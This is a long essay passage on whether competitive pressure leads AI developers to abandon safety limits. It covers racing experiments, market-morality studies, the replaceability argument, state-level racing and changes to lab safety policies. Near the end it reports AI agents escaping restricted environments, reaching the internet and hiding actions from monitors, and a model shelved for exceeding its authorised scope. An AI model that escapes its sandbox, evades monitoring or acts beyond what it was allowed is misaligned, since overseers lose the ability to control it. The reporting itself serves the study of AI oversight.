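| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Always Unsafe, against a Safe rival | Always Safe, against an Unsafe rival | Both always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

When the maximum risk is 10 percent, always playing Unsafe is better whatever the rival does. At 60 and 90 percent, a player does best by matching the rival. But real players could switch between Safe and Unsafe during the game, which made it easy to beat a rival who always chose Safe. In a nine-round game with a maximum risk of 90 percent, a single Unsafe move would win the race against such a rival with a 10 percent chance of a setback, for an average of about 99 points instead of 59.

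Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished the experiment. The main analysis covers 338 people and the 2,888 decisions they made after the first round. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected a player's general taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often that player chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. Players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time, and their choice of gamble did not help predict how they would play.

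The first result is strange, because two players who always chose Unsafe could expect to earn four times as much at 60 percent risk as at 90 percent. Perhaps few players worked this out, or £2 was too little for them to care. Fernández Domingos and Han think players were responding to each other more than to the level of risk.

The researchers added the 10 percent group later, and its members chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. This suggests that a low enough risk encourages recklessness, but about 69 percent of the players in this group were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. After adjusting for nationality and other characteristics, the difference in Unsafe choices between the groups was no longer statistically significant.

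### What predicted an Unsafe choice

After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. Patterns found this way are less reliable than successful predictions, because anyone who checks for enough possible patterns will find some that arose by chance.

The clearest pattern was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. In the fullest model, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move as after a Safe one (coefficient 0.607). At that ratio, a player who would choose Unsafe 50 percent of the time after a rival's Safe move would choose it about 65 percent of the time after an Unsafe one. This estimate applies to players who had just chosen Safe themselves and were in an average position in the race.

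The size of this effect depends on the method. The researchers originally planned to use a model that allows some pairs to be generally more reckless than others. In that model, the coefficient was only 0.28, or odds about 1.3 times as high, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this result was only just statistically significant, and it was not significant when the model left out players' first-round choices. After a round in which the player had chosen Unsafe, the estimates point slightly the other way. A simpler model, with one overall effect of position, showed no sign that players who were behind took more risks. Unsafe moves put a player ahead, so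 habitual risk-takers will often be in the lead, which could hide an effect of falling behind.

Players who chose Unsafe in the first round were also somewhat more likely to choose it later. Their odds of doing so were about 1.3 times as high in one model and 1.2 times as high in the fullest model, where the result could more easily be due to chance.

Everyone in the experiment had a rival, so it cannot show how people would have behaved without one. Players commonly copy each other in many kinds of repeated games, as Fernández Domingos and Han point out, so the copying here may be ordinary tit for tat rather than a special effect of racing.

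The experiment also put only the player who chose Unsafe at risk. That player was gambling with their own winnings, which a decent person could do without breaking any moral constraint. The loser could not suffer a setback, so when the risk was 90 percent, a player could even gain by staying half a step behind a reckless rival. In a real race, the developer that came second would not be protected if the winner's AI escaped human control.

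### Mice, money and repeated temptation

A better test of moral constraints compares how people act in and out of a market when their choices harm a third party. In *Morals and Markets*, Falk and Szech (2013) did this with mice left over from animal research, which would be killed unless participants saved them. Participants first watched a video of mice being gassed. Some then chose alone between receiving 10 euros and saving a mouse. Others bargained in pairs over how to split 20 euros, and if a pair agreed, their mouse died.

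Of the 124 people who decided alone, 46 percent took the money. Among the 36 sellers in the two-person market, 72 percent accepted 10 euros or less. Legal Planet's *On our reading list* (2013) reports that the figure rose to 76 percent in a market with seven buyers and nine sellers, where sellers asked for only about 5 euros. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values. A press release, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), compared their participants to shoppers who object to child labour but still look for the cheapest electronics.

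The economists Breyer and Weimann (2013), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, called the claim unfounded and argued that the results supported the opposite conclusion. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, pointed out that people who decided alone had made one choice, while those in the market had bargained ten times. A seller who accepted a low price even once counted as willing to let a mouse die for that price, so sellers in the market had more chances to be counted that way.

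To separate the two explanations, Bartling and colleagues ran an experiment in Zurich with 666 people. Participants could either take up to 20 Swiss francs for themselves or have the researchers donate 60 francs for surgery on a leprosy patient in India. In a separate test, 61 of 62 people expected most others to think taking the money was socially inappropriate. Some participants made the choice outside a market, and others bargained over the money. In each group, some did this once and others ten times. The table shows how many were willing to give up the donation for 10 francs or less.

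| | One round | At least once in ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Outside a market | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| In a market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

The market made almost no difference in a single round, and the five-point gap over ten rounds could easily be chance. Repetition made a large difference in both settings. Counting each person by their worst choice explains only part of that difference. When people are counted by their typical choice instead, about 57 percent would take 10 francs or less in the repeated games, with or without a market.

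People did not become steadily greedier from round to round. Among the 98 who chose repeatedly outside a market, 41 never changed their price, and about 42 percent of these would accept 10 francs or less, the same proportion as among people who chose only once. Among the 57 who changed their price, the share who would accept 10 francs or less was 42 percent at their most generous and 89 percent at their least generous. Bartling and colleagues suggest that behaving well in one round may have given people an excuse to behave badly in another, which psychologists call moral licensing. People may also have lapsed more readily because only one of the ten rounds counted, so each lapse had only a one in ten chance of depriving a patient of the donation.

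Bartling and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments do not rule out the possibility that markets erode moral conduct in other settings. The two-person market was a poor model of a race, because the buyer and seller needed each other's agreement and had no rivals. The larger market in the original study included rivals, but the share of sellers willing to let a mouse die was only four percentage points higher than in the two-person market.

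### Forty-five versions of the same test

The dispute over the mice shows how much can depend on the design of one experiment. Huber, Dreber and colleagues invited research teams to design their own experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour, and reported the results in *Competition and moral behavior* (2023). Every design needed one group that competed and one that did not. Ninety-five teams submitted designs, and the organisers ran 45 of them with 18,123 online participants, about 400 for each design.

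The designs varied widely. Huber and colleagues describe one in which people solved puzzles and reported their own scores, and those in the competing group earned a 70p bonus if they claimed more correct answers than someone else. In another, the person who did best in a group of 25 won £10. Everyone then decided how much of a separate 50p to give to charity. A third gave competitors only symbolic medals and then let them raise or lower other people's earnings.

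On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, with an effect of −0.086 in Cohen's *d*. This is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small. If moral behaviour follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen competitor would behave worse than someone randomly chosen from the other group about 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if competition had no effect.

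Even this may be an overestimate. The better-rated half of the designs showed no clear effect. In four designs, participants dropped out of the two groups at different rates, which can distort a comparison. The average effect in the other 41 was only about −0.065.

The results also varied widely. Four designs produced strong evidence that competition made people behave worse, one produced equally strong evidence that it made them behave better, and most produced no clear evidence either way. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effect has a standard deviation of about 0.17 across designs, twice the size of the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in roughly three designs out of ten. A researcher who picked a design at random could expect a result between −0.48 and 0.31, so a single experiment is weak evidence about competition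 in general.

In 26 of the 45 designs, the moral choice affected who won, so misconduct gave people an advantage, as skipping precautions might in an AI race. Huber and colleagues found no clear difference in competition's effect between these designs and the other 19, although competition might be expected to do most harm when misconduct helps people win. With so few designs, they could have missed a difference.

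Losing may affect conduct more than competing does. One of the 45 teams reported in The Conversation (2023) that people who had lost a number-guessing game became more dishonest, with an effect of −0.34, while winners did not change. This fits the idea that developers who fall behind are the most dangerous, which Stafford and colleagues' model of races between states predicts when enmity is high. But the finding was also exploratory and nobody had yet replicated it, so adding it to the weak evidence from the technological race does not make a strong case.

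### From volunteers to executives and governments

These experiments count against a strong version of premise 3, in which competition reliably makes people abandon their moral constraints. The average effect of competition is tiny, and much of the bad behaviour occurred without it. In Bonn, for example, almost half the people who decided alone let a mouse die for 10 euros.

The evidence better supports a weaker version of the premise, that people find it hard to keep a moral limit every time they could gain by breaking it. Frontier developers face a similar decision with each new model, and one bad decision about a sufficiently dangerous system could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Yet some people do keep their limits under repeated temptation. In the Zurich market, about 15 percent of people refused every sum they could have taken in all ten rounds. In a race, though, a few such people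 may not be enough to prevent a catastrophe if their rivals carry on.

The experiments cannot show how large these effects would be in AI companies. An AI company has billions at stake rather than a £2 prize, and a larger reward should make a limit harder to keep. But the possible harm is also far greater than the death of a mouse, which should make people more reluctant to cause it. No experiment can let volunteers put millions of lives at real risk, so nobody knows which difference matters more.

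The volunteers also decided quickly, anonymously and mostly against strangers. In the technological race they had two minutes for each decision. An executive can take weeks, consult colleagues and lawyers, talk to rivals and make public promises that would be embarrassing to break. These differences could strengthen moral constraints, or spread responsibility among so many people that nobody feels bound. Governments differ even more from the volunteers, since they answer to voters and may fear attack if a rival gets ahead.

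Competition could also make AI development less scrupulous without changing anyone's morals. If investors moved their money from cautious companies to reckless ones, or boards replaced leaders who held back, people with fewer limits would gradually take charge. The experiments could not detect this effect because the researchers randomly chose who competed and removed nobody for behaving well.

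## The argument that someone else will build it anyway

Some people enter the AI race because of their scruples. They rely on the replaceability argument, that building something dangerous is permissible, or even right, because someone else would build it anyway. Hinton's "normal excuse" was a modest version, since he claimed only that his work had made no difference. AI companies use a more ambitious one, in which their work makes the outcome better:

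1. Somebody will build the system whatever we do.
2. A catastrophe is less likely if a more careful developer builds it.
3. We are more careful than the others.
4. So we may build it, and perhaps we should.

Someone who believes that a system could kill millions of people normally has a reason not to build it. Under the replaceability argument, that belief becomes a reason to build it, because leaving something so dangerous to careless people would be worse.

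The argument also replaces a fixed limit on risk with a comparison with rivals. A developer that would never accept more than a 1 percent chance of catastrophe would have to stop at 2 percent, but one that only has to be safer than its rivals could go ahead at 40 percent if theirs was 50 percent.

### The founding of OpenAI and Anthropic

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI (reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*). He thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a non-profit so that the technology would belong to the world. OpenAI was announced that December.

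Altman's email contains the first step of the argument but does not explain why the new laboratory would be more careful than Google. Musk worried about who would hold the power. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016* quotes his fear that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind "could create an AGI dictatorship". That fear is a reason to want someone else to build AGI first, but it has little to do with whether the system they built would escape control.

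The founders planned some precautions. In a November 2015 email that OpenAI later published, Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. This would have limited what the laboratory released, but not what it built. Altman had also planned a public letter about regulation, but in an email quoted by The Decoder, he suggested holding it back until the laboratory was under way, when he expected more people to support it. Waiting may have been the right tactic, but it meant starting a new competitor before asking for rules.

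Dario Amodei and six other former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic says its founders thought AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, "but we aren't confident it will go well". According to Dubach's *Two Anthropics*, half of their thesis is that powerful AI will arrive whether or not safety-minded companies reach the frontier. Anthropic later described its position as "a calculated bet" that having safety-focused developers at the frontier is better than leaving it to others. The online commenter kouteiheika quotes this statement and scoffs at it, pointing to Anthropic's work for the US Department of Defense.

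Altman wanted OpenAI to be an alternative to Google, and six years later some of its researchers left to start an alternative to OpenAI. Each new company makes the first step of the argument look more plausible to the next, because one more developer would carry on if the next company stayed out. Whether these companies remained as careful as they intended is a separate question that depends on what they did once they were competing.

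### George and the weapons laboratory

Philosophers discussed this kind of reasoning decades before AI companies existed. In *Against Utilitarianism*, the British philosopher Bernard Williams describes George, who has a new doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. His wife has to work, and the strain is harming the children. An older chemist can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George opposes chemical warfare, but if he refuses, the post will go to a man without his scruples who would probably pursue the research with more zeal.

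Consequentialists, who judge an act by its overall results, have a good case for telling George to accept. The research would go more slowly, and his family would be better off. If he refuses, he keeps his conscience clear but leaves the people the weapons might kill at greater risk.

Williams objected that utilitarians, the consequentialists who measure results by well-being, treat this answer as obvious. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) points out that he did not say it must be wrong. He thought utilitarians left out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than for what others do. He connected this idea with integrity. If George spends his working life on weapons he opposes because of what another chemist would otherwise do, the other man's plans have replaced George's own convictions.

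Another objection is that being replaceable does not excuse complicity. A getaway driver is an accomplice to a robbery even if the gang could have called three other drivers. If being replaceable were an excuse, any of the four could use it, and none of them would be to blame for driving the car.

In 1975 another British philosopher, Jonathan Glover, examined the excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (Polish translation: Glover, 2003). He noted that it would justify even working as a hired killer, since somebody else is always willing to do the job. But Glover defended consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, and he thought the excuse was hard for anyone with that view to refute.

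Glover's main reply was that people who use the excuse often overlook some effects of their choice. A scientist who turns down weapons work can look for more useful research, which the person who takes the job might never have done. Refusing on principle may make weapons research less respectable among colleagues, and it leaves the scientist free to campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Someone who takes the job planning to work slowly has to keep lying about it, and may find it hard to stay honest elsewhere. These effects can also grow into what Glover called spirals, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it.

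Williams doubted that such effects would change the answer for George. George is not well known enough to set an example, and other chemists have probably made up their minds already. That seems right for an unknown graduate, but rivals, investors and governments notice when a new AI company enters the race.

Glover also rejected the idea that a contribution too small to notice does no harm. He imagined a hundred armed bandits who each steal one villager's plate of beans. They later return with moral doubts, so each bandit takes a single bean from each of a hundred plates. No bandit has noticeably harmed any one villager, yet the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm. By the same reasoning, an engineer in a company of thousands cannot dismiss their share of the risk as too small to matter.

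Glover accepted the excuse when the side effects of taking the job are too weak to outweigh the benefits. His example was a scientist with no influence, a large family and little hope of other work. He rejected what he called the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who held that a brave person refuses to take part in lies even if they come to rule the world. Glover thought that following this principle when it leads to more deaths gives too much weight to one's own purity. He added that we can admire someone's reluctance to kill and still think it led them to the wrong decision in a particular case.

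Even if George should take the job, it does not follow that a careful company should enter an AI race. George would fill a post that exists anyway, so the laboratory would have the same number of chemists, whereas a new company adds a competitor. George would also do good by working less hard than the chemist who would otherwise be hired, but a company that worked slowly would fall behind and lose the influence it had entered the race to gain. A safety researcher who takes a vacant post at an existing AI company is much closer to George's position.

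### When a careful entrant makes things worse

An invented example shows how much this difference matters. Suppose a reckless developer leads the field, and its system would have a 25 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A careful developer, whose system would have a 5 percent chance, is deciding whether to enter. If it enters, it has a 50 percent chance of winning, but the leader has to hurry, which raises the risk from the leader's system to 35 percent.

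The total risk after entry is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 35 = 20 percent. This is less than 25 percent, so entering lowers the total risk even though it makes the leader more dangerous.

Suppose the careful developer also has to hurry, and the risk from its own system rises to 20 percent. The total risk becomes 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 35 = 27.5 percent, so its entry has made a catastrophe more likely. The newcomer is still more careful than its rival. The premises of the replaceability argument are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow because they leave out how entry changes everyone's behaviour.

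If the leader's risk is 35 percent and each side is equally likely to win, the newcomer's entry reduces the total risk only if its own risk is below 15 percent. If its own risk is 20 percent, it would need to win more than two-thirds of the time to reduce the total.

The first step matters just as much. Suppose the newcomer does keep its risk at 5 percent, so that entry brings the total to 20. If there was a 30 percent chance that the leader would have given up or been stopped, the risk without the newcomer was 17.5 percent, and entering was a mistake. Someone who treats the technology as inevitable will ignore the chance that the leader would not have built it.

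The argument can also justify one company's entry but not the next one's. Suppose a third developer, also with a risk of 5 percent, joins the favourable version of the race, and each of the three now wins a third of the time. If the extra pressure raises the first careful developer's risk to 15 percent and the reckless one's to 45, the total risk rises from 20 percent to about 21.7. The third developer's entry therefore does harm, even though it is as careful as the second was when it entered.

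A company might do good in ways that these numbers don't include, such as by publishing safety research or persuading governments to regulate. But it might equally draw money and talent into the race. Amodei writes that safety advocates, including Anthropic, have campaigned for transparency laws and controls on chip exports, but that these measures "are not enough". If a company counts its political influence as a benefit of entering the race, it should therefore count only what that influence has achieved.

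### Staying ahead of a rival state

Governments and AI companies also apply the replaceability argument to countries. According to *Against racing to AGI*, Altman and Amodei have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing artificial general intelligence before authoritarian states do. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win the race.

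This version of the argument is harder to answer because a country does not have to be more careful than its rival. It only has to believe that its own victory would be better. Suppose that the reckless leader in the invented example is a dictatorship that would use a successful system to dominate the world. If a democracy stays out, the result is certain to be either catastrophe or domination. If it enters, even in the less favourable version of the example, there is a 27.5 percent chance of catastrophe and a 32.5 percent chance that the dictatorship wins and keeps control of its system. That leaves a 40 percent chance of avoiding both. The democracy would have a reason to enter even if it thought domination only about 6 percent as bad as a catastrophe.

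Supporters of staying ahead also argue that a leading country, like a leading company, may have time to spare for safety. Some safety research may need very capable systems, both to study and to help with the work. And if AI starts to speed up AI research, a lead of a few months could grow quickly, so a country that waited for proof that its rival was racing might find out too late.

The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept several of these assumptions in *Against racing to AGI* but conclude that racing is in no country's interest. They start from the usual prisoner's dilemma and revise its payoffs in three stages. The table shows one country's payoffs at each stage.

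| Stage | Neither races | Only this country races | Only the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Greater dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Doubts about what the winner gains | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first revision reflects dangers that remain even if researchers learn to make AI do what its users want. The winner of a race could misuse it, or a losing country could start a war to avoid being dominated. AI might also help a country locate its enemy's nuclear submarines, which would make a surprise attack more tempting. A race also leaves too little time for laws and treaties, and if development goes twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems.

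The second revision concerns whether the winner could dominate the loser. A small lead might not be enough, and a large one may be hard to keep. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies' security is generally thought to reach only level two or three on a five-level scale, so a determined state could steal their models. It could also sabotage or bomb their data centres.

These two revisions do not defeat the case for racing. In the third row of the table, a country that races does as well as one that holds back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. So a country should still race unless it is certain its rival will hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could have gone further, because if the winner cannot dominate, losing should also be less terrible. If being the only one to hold back were worth more than 1, a country would never do better by racing.

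As the table stands, their conclusion depends on the last row, where holding back is the better choice if the chance that the rival will also hold back is above one in three. However, they intend the numbers to show only the order of preference, and they do not estimate how likely the rival is to hold back. They also take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless, because they consider such certainty unrealistic.

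They are right that a rival's choice can depend on one's own. In the invented example, suppose that the dictatorship might hold back if the democracy did, and that if both held back, the risk of catastrophe would fall to 5 percent and there would be no domination. Even a democracy that thought domination just as bad as catastrophe should hold back if the chance that the dictatorship would follow was above about 42 percent. Chinese officials who fear American domination could use the same calculation to justify racing, and each American step to stay ahead would make their fear more reasonable.

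### What would decide the question

The first question is whether the rival state is racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought in 2025 that no race between states had begun, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems and researchers still moved between countries. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither public statements nor the available investment evidence showed that China was racing towards artificial general intelligence. Large state spending or a sudden turn to secrecy would be evidence against their view, although a government might make the same changes because it feared that the other side was racing.

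The case for staying ahead also depends on whether the lead would last long enough to be useful and whether the leader would use it to be careful. If spies can copy a model within weeks, racing adds danger without securing a useful lead. If a country has a secure lead but keeps going at full speed for fear of losing it, the extra time doesn't improve safety. The case is much stronger if the leader commits in advance to slowing down at a particular level of danger and outsiders can check that it does.

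Cooperation depends most on whether countries can check what their rivals are doing. If monitoring AI chips works, a country that holds back runs much less risk of being overtaken. But if a rival can evade the monitoring, an agreement would mainly restrain the country that complied. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also discuss threats to sabotage a rival's most advanced projects, which might slow both sides for a time. They doubt this would remain stable, because a country that could no longer stop its rival with cyberattacks might turn to missiles.

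A country can also lengthen its lead without speeding up, by denying its rival advanced chips. This avoids some of the danger of racing and is compatible with strict safety rules at home. But the rival may see the restrictions as an attempt to dominate and respond by racing harder, so a government that wants both a longer lead and an agreement may have to offer to relax them in return for inspections.

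## How AI developers have kept and dropped their own limits

Frontier developers have published limits on what they will build, and keeping some of those limits later required sacrifices. Their responses are more direct evidence about premise 3, that competition and momentum override moral constraints, than the behaviour of volunteers offered a £2 prize. They also bear on premise 2, that nothing outside the builders reliably stops them, because we can examine who or what was responsible whenever a company did stop.

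A pause is stronger evidence against premise 3 if it is expensive, begins before anyone is hurt, and continues while rivals keep working. Even a company with no scruples might halt work after a public accident to repair its product and reassure customers.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for reducing catastrophic risks. It defined levels of AI capability and the precautions each level required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate precautions in place before reaching the next level. In the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures fall behind.

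Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge. Semafor describes the old rule as a binary trigger that required Anthropic to stop training any model that reached a certain threshold, unless the company could be certain the model would be safe. The new policy allows more flexible responses. Press reports at the time, including Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), said that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

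Firstpost reported that Anthropic attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. One executive told TIME magazine that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic's own announcement (2026) instead emphasised what the company had learned about the policy's strengths and shortcomings over more than two years. The company said it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has chapters on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, Risk Reports and outside review of those reports, and an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

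This is the clearest case for premise 3, because the company itself named competition as a reason for dropping the limit. The decision may still have been right, since in the invented game with two developers, staying careful alone against a fast rival hardly lowers the chance of catastrophe. The condition about a significant lead also fits the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, where only a leader far enough ahead can choose complete safety without losing the race.

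But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and a promise to stop is most useful when rivals are close, because that is when a developer is most tempted to carry on. A public promise can also persuade those rivals to be careful, as it does in the middle range of the invented game. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many people who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and he asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't.

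Whether Anthropic broke its word depends on what it had promised. In the first version of the policy, the company said it would update the policy regularly, so it was allowed to change the text. People who relied on the pledge could still reasonably have expected updates to refine it rather than remove it. As far as the public knows, Anthropic never had to stop training a model because of the pledge, so nobody can say whether the company would have honoured it.

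According to Semafor, a board member defended the new version of Anthropic's pledge by writing that the company should not be "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his sailors tie him to the mast because he knows that the Sirens' song will make him want to steer towards them. The ropes work because he cannot undo them himself. Anthropic's pledge was never as binding, because the company wrote it, interpreted it and could amend it.

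The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four versions after 3.0, for a total of nine in less than three years. Frequent changes make it harder for outsiders to hold the company to any particular version, though a policy on fast-changing technology should probably change often, and a revision can make it stricter.

Voluntary policies can also lead to rules that a company cannot amend. GovAI says that frameworks like Anthropic's became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. But thezvi points out, in his essay on Amodei's November proposals, that Anthropic wrote a document to comply with the California law, separate from its own policy. He worries that a company can make promises to the regulator while basing its real decisions on a different set.

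### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company tracks AI capabilities that create new risks of severe harm, such as help with biological and chemical weapons. The April 2025 version added a clause under which OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause, among them Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to human existence.

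In its post announcing the framework, OpenAI defended the clause by listing four conditions. Before adjusting its requirements, it would rigorously confirm that the risks had changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also publicly acknowledge the adjustment and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably meaning more protective than the rival's.

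The condition about overall risk is a version of the replaceability argument. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99 percent of requests for help with a biological weapon, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards block only half. A determined terrorist could use the rival's model, so OpenAI could argue that lowering its own rate to 90 percent would add almost nothing to the danger.

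That reasoning works only while the rival's model remains available. If the rival repairs its safeguards a month later, OpenAI's weaker ones become the easier target unless OpenAI tightens them again. If every developer adopts the same clause, one careless release could loosen standards across the industry. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival would limit the decline in standards but might not prevent it. In the example, a company could meet that requirement by blocking 51 percent of requests, so preventing a steep decline depends mostly on the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met that condition.

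The clause only permits OpenAI to lower its safeguards, so it is weaker evidence for premise 3 than Anthropic's revision, which removed a limit already in force. Still, both companies changed their policies so that what they require of themselves can depend on what their competitors do.

### The pauses of 2026

The table lists the main occasions in the second half of 2026 when the two companies held work back.

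| What the company held back | How long | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, announced 18 August | The Hugging Face attack and signs of dangerous hacking ability |
| OpenAI: its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | The same |
| Anthropic: outside cyber evaluations and higher-risk training | Several weeks for the training, announced 31 August | The Hugging Face attack and less severe incidents at Anthropic |
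| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | A model gained limited internet access |
| OpenAI: the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date reported in September | Poor results in internal safety tests |
| Anthropic: pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | No incident, according to the company |

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model improves by earning rewards for doing tasks well. The pause came after the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might have what OpenAI calls critical cybersecurity capability. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes OpenAI as saying it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" to meet higher safety standards.

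Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the work caused significant costs and delays to frontier research, and that the new monitoring added an estimated 20 percent to the computing power needed for the activity it covered. OpenAI also told its staff to expect interruptions. Staff are supposed to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary is false. Such a rule is useful because the company decides what to do before anyone faces a deadline, although the people who apply it still work for the company.

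OpenAI delayed Astra but restarted its largest run on 28 August, according to its own post *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing Astra to selected customers in early September.

Anthropic's August measures are harder to assess. The company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. Halting an evaluation can reduce immediate danger, since AI agents had been attacking real targets during such tests, but it also means that outsiders learn less about what the model can do. Unlike a pause in training, it does not in itself slow development.

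OpenAI paused training in September after one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI's account of agents that escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding their activity from its monitors.

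Outsiders could confirm only part of this. In October METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described weaknesses they found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions unmonitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told both organisations it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes.

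The shelved release is a different kind of case because OpenAI apparently had a finished model and a planned date. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI gave up the revenue from an October release. But few businesses would trust their files to a model that does things nobody authorised, so holding it back may have been good commercial judgement as well as restraint.

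Anthropic's delay in November comes closest to a strong test. Amodei said the company was not responding to a safety or security incident, or to a credible worry about one. Business Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that the company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and that it would extend the delay if it had not made satisfactory progress by January. It had also recently paused the general release of new frontier models. According to UA.News, dozens of engineers moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and more than a hundred other employees were to follow. All this happened within weeks of the company's stock market listing, when new shareholders might have wanted growth.

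The delay set Anthropic back less than it might have, because the company continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei acknowledged would make up some of the lost time. Anthropic's shares rose about 10 percent, to $101.10, on the day of the announcement. One day's trading is weak evidence of what investors thought about the delay, but there was no sign that they punished the company for it.

### Fourteen days instead of sixty

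On the same day, Anthropic announced that after training a model that advanced the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using that model for research on more capable successors. The delay was meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. Earlier that month, METR had published findings that Anthropic's models were already improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

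Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. Business Standard attributes Anthropic's shorter wait to pressure on AI companies to keep up with competitors and satisfy investors. Amodei answered that Anthropic might lengthen its wait, and that even a short one stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

The shorter wait delays Anthropic's progress by less than two weeks, because the rule as reported applies only to the new model and researchers can keep using the previous one. If the new model would let them work 20 percent faster, they would lose about three days' work in a 14-day wait and 18 days' work in a 90-day wait.

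A company can ask for a rule without hypocrisy even if it does not yet follow that rule alone. A fishing company can support a strict quota for the whole fleet and still refuse to cut its own catch to that level while others take the fish. But the difference between the rule Anthropic asks for and what it does on its own gives a rough idea of how much it will give up without such a rule, at least for now. UA.News quotes Amodei's view that the only way to ensure widespread compliance is "to enshrine it in law".

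### Employees and executives ask for outside limits

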